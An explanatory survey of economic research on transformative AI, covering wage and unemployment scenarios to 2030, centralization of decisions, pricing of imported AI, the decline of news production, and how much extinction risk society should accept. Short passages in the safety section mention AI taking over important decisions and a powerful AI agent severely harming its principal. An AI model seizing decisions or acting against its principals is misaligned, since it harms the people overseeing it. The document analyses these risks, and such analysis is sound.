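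Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal then ask when a government should care whether people work at all. If a job gives the worker only pay and satisfaction, and she judges both correctly, she can decide for herself whether the wage is worth it. The draft identifies two reasons to intervene:

- **Externalities** are effects on other people. Work may build friendships across a town or help keep its politics stable, and no employer pays for that.
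- **Internalities** are effects on the worker herself that she fails to take into account. Someone may quit for the free time and not foresee how lonely she will be.

Suppose a job pays $5 an hour and the worker wants at least $7 to do it, but her work is worth another $4 an hour to her neighbors. She quits, even though the job's total value of $9 an hour exceeds the $7 she wants. A subsidy of at least $2 an hour would keep her in the job. Economists have little idea how large the benefits to others are in such cases, and these benefits might shrink if people found company elsewhere.

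Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, expects AI to change jobs first, then the structure of the economy, and finally to make people rethink what their lives are for. In their introduction, Agrawal and colleagues describe her historical parallel: women found purposes beyond housework after machines took over much of it. For many of those women, however, the new purpose was a paid job, which weakens the parallel. Stevenson expects care, creativity and human connection to matter more. Restrepo is less hopeful. In his model of an economy transformed by AI, hardly anyone would notice if half of all workers stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse. He thinks people would lose the sense that others depend on them.

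### Three scenarios for 2030

The pain of the transition depends partly on what limits automation. In Restrepo's model, if compute is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise. If compute is plentiful but firms lack the algorithms to automate more tasks, each breakthrough can displace workers suddenly. People whose tasks are hard to automate earn a large premium until machines can do the last of those tasks.

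Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues at the Anthropic Institute estimate AI's economic effects over the next few years in Anthropic's scenario paper of September 2026. Their model divides American jobs into cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, and all others. AI directly affects only the cognitive jobs, which make up 62% of employment. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so when AI makes office work cheap, firms want more of everything that goes with it, including electricians and drivers. Pay in cognitive jobs falls relative to pay in other jobs, and displaced workers look for work outside their field. Unemployment rises because the search takes time. Owners of capital also gain, and they gain more when new machines are slow to build.

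The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it, how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how quickly those workers find new jobs.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labor share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
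| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, relative to no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, relative to no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Without AI, the model economy grows by 2% a year, with a labor share of 60%, unemployment of 3.8% and TFP growth of 1%. Only the extreme scenario therefore meets the agenda's definition of transformative AI, although growth in the substantial scenario would exceed that of the best year of the dot-com boom.

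In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but total labor income is only 0.5% higher. Nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital. A wage tax would raise about as much as it would have without AI, while far more people would need help. Korinek and his co-authors calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up for what cognitive workers lose. They know of no precedent for a transfer on that scale in response to new technology.

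Some of these figures depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can yet check. If capital is harder to expand than assumed, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2% below its path without AI instead of 9.7% above it. If cognitive wages adjust immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers is only 2.6%, but their pay falls by 42%. The model also leaves out the fall in spending that usually follows mass layoffs, as well as robots, which could threaten the large raises for electricians.

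The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which barely diverge before 2028. Korinek told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads. Readers can enter their own assumptions in an online tool, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

The team also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. Respondents thought a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal search. When the team fed these answers into the model, it gave a median GDP gain of 8.6% and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. That match is weaker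 evidence than it looks, because the team took every parameter the survey didn't cover from the substantial scenario, and only 3,259 people answered all five questions. Opinions also varied widely. About 30% expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half.

### Signs so far

Young workers are the most likely to feel the effects early, because a firm can stop hiring without firing anyone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported a similar pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), with permanent hiring of young people falling more in exposed occupations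 since late 2022 but no discernible fall in total headcount.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young people there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy. The American and French comparisons between occupations make a general slowdown a less complete explanation in those countries, but they don't rule out other problems specific to fields like software.

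The labor share is also falling, though it had been declining for decades before chatbots appeared. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the year is on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026). The figure omits the earnings of the self-employed, so it isn't comparable with the 60% in the Anthropic model.

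Exposure to AI is a poor guide to who would suffer most. In the NBER volume, Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre compare workers' exposure with their capacity to adapt to losing a job. Agrawal and colleagues report that exposure and capacity to adapt tend to rise together, so many of the most exposed workers are also well placed to cope. The exceptions are 7.2 million Americans, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, with high exposure and little capacity to adapt. In the Anthropic paper, however, unemployed sales and office workers who find jobs leave cognitive work 28% of the time, compared with 10% for managers and professionals. Clerks may be more ready to change fields, but less able to afford a period without work or a cut in pay.

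### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek released a four-sentence public statement called "We Must Act Now", which they organized with Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR. According to the statement, AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The passages quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) warn of large-scale job losses, express hope for major gains in living standards, and call for institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

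More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories included Michael Spence, Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) also names Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed.

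The signers have different forecasts. Acemoglu, whose forecast of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest, could sign the statement alongside Korinek because it describes only what AI "may" and "could" do. Acemoglu wants to redirect the technology, while Korinek stresses how little time there is to prepare. In a November essay that is not a reply to the statement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also favor institutional reform. But their view that people and organizations determine the pace of change is hard to reconcile with a transformation much faster than the Industrial Revolution.

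In Restrepo's model, the goal of AI that complements people is difficult for a different reason. Policy might slow automation, but once compute is abundant, machines do all the work that growth depends on, and institutions can only settle who receives the income.

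## Power, rivalry between countries, information and safety

Institutions can share the income from AI only if they have the power to make AI's owners comply. The agenda's fourth challenge is about this power, both political and economic. In the 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues connect it to an old debate among economists about socialist planning.

### Hayek's shopkeeper

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek explained why a central planner could not run an economy efficiently. The knowledge needed for good decisions is spread across millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what her customers like, and a farmer knows his soil. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't put it into words, so they cannot send it to a planning office. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide. Even if all the information did arrive, no human mind could process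 it, an obstacle that Herbert Simon later made precise.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens both obstacles. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example of two cafés in a chain. Contracts cannot cover everything, so the managers and headquarters bargain over the profits afterwards, and whoever owns a café keeps it if the talks fail. Owning the café gives a manager a better fallback, and so more reason to learn the neighborhood's tastes.

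Suppose at first that knowledge is no obstacle. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort gains value when headquarters runs both cafés together, and α the fraction of that effort's ordinary value that she could realize alone. Leaving out what is the same in both cases, the model's bargaining rule gives her a return on effort of λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership is more efficient whenever

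λ > 1 + 3α

With α at 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%.

If a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge and she cannot hand that knowledge over, headquarters gains nothing by owning the building, because it still needs her to run the café. Under headquarters' ownership, she also loses her fallback and makes less effort. Local ownership is therefore better, as Hayek thought.

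AI changes this if it can learn what she knows from sales records, sensors and transcripts. Headquarters can then own the knowledge along with the café, and the condition above applies again. AI also lets headquarters process more. If it can handle only K of its N cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, λ must exceed 6 if headquarters can handle 20 of the cafés, but only 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

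Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs in retailing that information technology can centralize decisions. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies stores received instructions from software at headquarters on when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The share of American retail sales and employment at single-store businesses fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. However, these examples predate modern AI, and large chains had other advantages, such as cheaper supplies.

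AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local operators. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's headquarters holds much of its tacit knowledge, such as how to market its products or manage its suppliers, while the local routines are already in the franchise manual. A café owner with a capable AI system could forecast demand herself and leave the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but expect centralization to prevail where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. The dispute is therefore largely about the size of λ, which nobody has measured for transformative AI.

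Acemoglu's (2023) deeper objection is that Hayek was concerned with how people create information as they adapt to change, as well as with how they use it. An AI system trained on a manager's past decisions may miss what she would have noticed next year. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that local decisions may work better in turbulent times, and that laws or public preferences could keep people in charge of some choices, such as criminal sentences.

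### Who controls the models

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal describe two opposing forces in the AI industry. Larger models have kept performing better, and few companies can afford to train the largest, which concentrates the industry. But the price of any given level of performance falls quickly, and anyone can download and run an open model, which makes the industry less concentrated. Both can happen at once, since one company could monopolize the best model while dozens sell slightly weaker ones. That company's power would depend on how much buyers need the best model. A drug company racing for a patent might need it more than a bank that wants summaries of customer letters.

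In the industries that use AI, concentration may rise and then fall. In a model calibrated to current data, Firooz (2026) finds that wider adoption would probably reduce concentration from today's level, because smaller firms that start using AI would take sales from the large ones.

AI might weaken democracy even if everyone has cheap access to it. Roger Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Industrial technology created millions of networking jobs because motors replaced muscle and electric circuits carried information. Myerson thinks the literate middle class that filled these jobs may have helped democracy spread. AI can replace networkers, and he fears that a few people will direct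 ever larger organizations. He wants to reinforce the local foundations of political institutions, and suggests taxing AI to subsidize education.

The link between office jobs and democracy is plausible but hard to prove, since many other things changed in the same century. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* makes a related argument that doesn't depend on that link. Governments that need people's labor have had to give them a say in return. A government that could fund itself from its data centers, as some now do from oil, would have less reason to give people a say.

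### Countries that import AI

The agenda has one very broad question about geoeconomics, covering trade, security, inequality between countries and global governance. In the draft, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal ask, among other things, whether autonomous weapons would deter wars or make them easier to start, and how countries with little technology of their own could avoid being left behind.

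Athey and Scott Morton (2025) answer part of the economic question in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, a paper in the NBER volume. They model a small country that buys its AI from a foreign supplier. Some of its workers can suffer a "double harm": their real wages fall when cheap AI arrives, and fall again when the supplier raises the price. The second fall is surprising because a higher price for a machine normally helps the workers it competes with.

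In a made-up example, call centers pay $10 for an hour of work until AI can do the same work for $2. The workers they lay off crowd into cleaning and similar jobs, where pay falls to $7. The AI supplier then raises its fee to $6. People still cost more than AI, so call centers rehire no one and wages stay at $7. But the work now costs call centers three times as much, and they pass some of the increase on to customers, including the people they laid off. The fees also go abroad instead of becoming income at home. The supplier can charge up to about $7 before firms go back to human workers, so its maximum fee falls as workers' alternatives get worse.

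The supplier can also charge firms a fixed fee for access, which keeps some out of the market and leaves consumers with less choice. If a government caps only one of the two fees, the supplier raises the other. Athey and Scott Morton find that regulating both fees can make the country better off, especially if the government also helps displaced workers move into fields where they are productive, such as health care or education.

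If several suppliers competed, fees would stay close to cost and the second harm would largely disappear, but the first could remain. The main model leaves out exports. Including them could make the outcome worse for a country that now sells call center services abroad, because AI would lower the world price of those services.

A foreign government could also restrict a country's supply of AI. A country that runs a model on its own computers can keep using it if relations worsen, but one that uses the model over the internet depends on a supplier that can raise the price or cut off the service.

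### When producing information stops paying

The agenda's questions about information concern the balance of truth and misinformation, and what happens when people can't tell real data from synthetic data. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) argue in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* that AI could leave people less well informed even if it never told them anything false.

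The idea comes from a paradox that Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1980. If market prices already reflected all available information, nobody would pay to collect it, and soon there would be none for prices to reflect. News has a similar problem. Newspapers pay for investigations with the advertising their readers attract. If an AI system summarizes an article and readers never visit the newspaper, it loses that income but still has to pay for the investigation. Search engines, by contrast, usually named and linked to their sources.

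In the model, information goes out of date at a constant rate, so somebody has to keep replacing it. With the numbers Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use for illustration, the flow of new information is

I = (1−m) × v/c

where m is the share of people's search time that goes to intermediaries such as AI systems, v is the value of new information and c the cost of producing it. If m rises from 20% to 40%, producers lose a quarter of their visits and at first produce a quarter less. The total stock of information ends up about a fifth smaller. Existing knowledge also helps people produce more, so a stock that shrinks too far cannot recover. In this example that happens once m passes roughly 50%, and the stock then falls to zero. These figures are not forecasts, but they show that the decline need not be gradual.

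In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, nobody produces lies if 60% of readers can recognize them and they cost half as much to produce as the truth. If AI cuts their cost to 30% of the cost of the truth, lies make up 59% of new content. AI could also help readers detect lies, but Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suspect that it currently helps liars more.

Several things could prevent a collapse. AI may make reporting cheaper as well as less profitable, and it is unclear which effect is stronger. Summaries can also increase interest in a subject and send some readers to the source. The model covers producers who depend on visits for income, while statistical offices and universities mostly have other income. AI errors also help, because people who can't rely on an AI system still check the original. This protection will weaken as the systems improve, which is why Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think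 the danger could come well before TAI.

The most direct remedy is to make AI companies pay for what they use. Stiglitz complained to Fortune (2026) that they take material from the media without having to pay for it. Competition between AI companies might not help. A monopolist would have a reason to keep its sources in business, but each of many competitors could leave that expense to the others. A policy that used competition to protect importing countries from high AI fees could therefore make the information problem worse.

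### Growth against extinction

On safety, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask when the economic gains from TAI justify a risk of human extinction. Charles Jones turned this into a calculation in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). Suppose that building TAI carries a one-time probability p of killing everyone. Society should accept the risk if

(1−p) × W_AI > W_0

where W_AI is expected welfare with AI if humanity survives and W_0 is welfare without AI. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − W_0/W_AI.

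The growth models described earlier give a sense of how rich AI might make people. How much that would improve their welfare also depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, so there is no limit to how much AI could add. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much, so in both cases welfare can't rise above a fixed level.

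For a simplified example, suppose that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in it. With today's consumption set at 1, welfare per year is 6 + ln c when γ is 1, 7 − 1/c when γ is 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) when γ is 3. The highest acceptable risks of extinction are then:

| γ | If AI raises consumption tenfold | If AI raises consumption without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | approaches 100% |
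| 2 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 7.7% |

Unlimited wealth hardly changes the answer once γ is 2 or more, because a tenfold increase already brings people close to the ceiling.

The pattern is stronger in the calibrated figures. With AI-driven growth of 10% a year, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts the acceptable risk at 33% when γ is 1, but at 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3. These cutoffs are lower than those in the table partly because people would also get richer without AI. Longer lives would raise the acceptable risk. If AI doubled people's lifespans as well as raising their consumption tenfold, the 13% in the table would become 57%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

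Jones then asks how much to spend on reducing the risk. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effectively the money reduces the risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most versions of his full model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

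Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion for scenarios in which AI takes over important decisions. They find that if nobody can eliminate the extinction risk, society may do better not to build TAI at all, unless welfare has no upper limit. Even then, they find that a large safety budget is worthwhile.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows p. An article in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, calls the extinction probabilities that Jones collected "guesstimates", and Jones admits that the question at first seemed to him too open-ended for standard economics. He replies that the models are meant to show which forces matter, not to give an exact answer. This is more convincing for the spending estimate than for the decision whether to build TAI. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the same rough calculation would still justify spending 0.5% of GDP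 a year, well over $100 billion in the United States. But economists could reasonably disagree about γ by enough to move the acceptable risk from 33% to 2%. Someone who thinks p is 10% would then conclude that TAI should be built under one value of γ and should not be built under the other.

### Racing and liability

Jones's formula describes how much risk society as a whole should accept, but AI companies make the decisions. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal call the race between these companies an externality, because the winner gets the reward while everyone shares the risk. They see similar races among countries and among researchers who want to advance their careers.

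Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by releasing a model six months early, but doing so adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs the world $5 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the company should wait. But if it bears almost none of the harm, it will release the model anyway. It may also see no point in waiting if a competitor is about to release something equally dangerous.

Liability law is one remedy. If the company had to pay for all the damage it caused, a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage would mean an expected loss of $50 billion, and it would wait. But a company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 billion and the early release is profitable again. Liability also cannot work after an extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. It therefore works best for accidents that a company could survive, and the largest risks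 require insurance or rules that apply in advance.

A government's rules would do little to slow foreign competitors, so it may fear that restraining its own companies will let another country get ahead. Myerson nonetheless thinks caution is most needed in the countries that adopt AI first.

Another question in the agenda is how economists could help align AI with what people want. Economists have long studied how to write contracts for employees whose actions the employer can't fully observe. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* notes that a well-known result by Gabriel Carroll favors simple contracts that pay a fixed share of output. Carroll assumes that nothing the employee does can severely harm the employer, which is not a safe assumption about a powerful AI system.

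The same guide lists open models as an unsolved problem for liability. Once a developer publishes a model's files, it can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them. Open models are also among the strongest forces against concentrated power, so a rule that made developers pay for every later misuse could reduce misuse but increase the concentration of power, which is another of the agenda's dangers.
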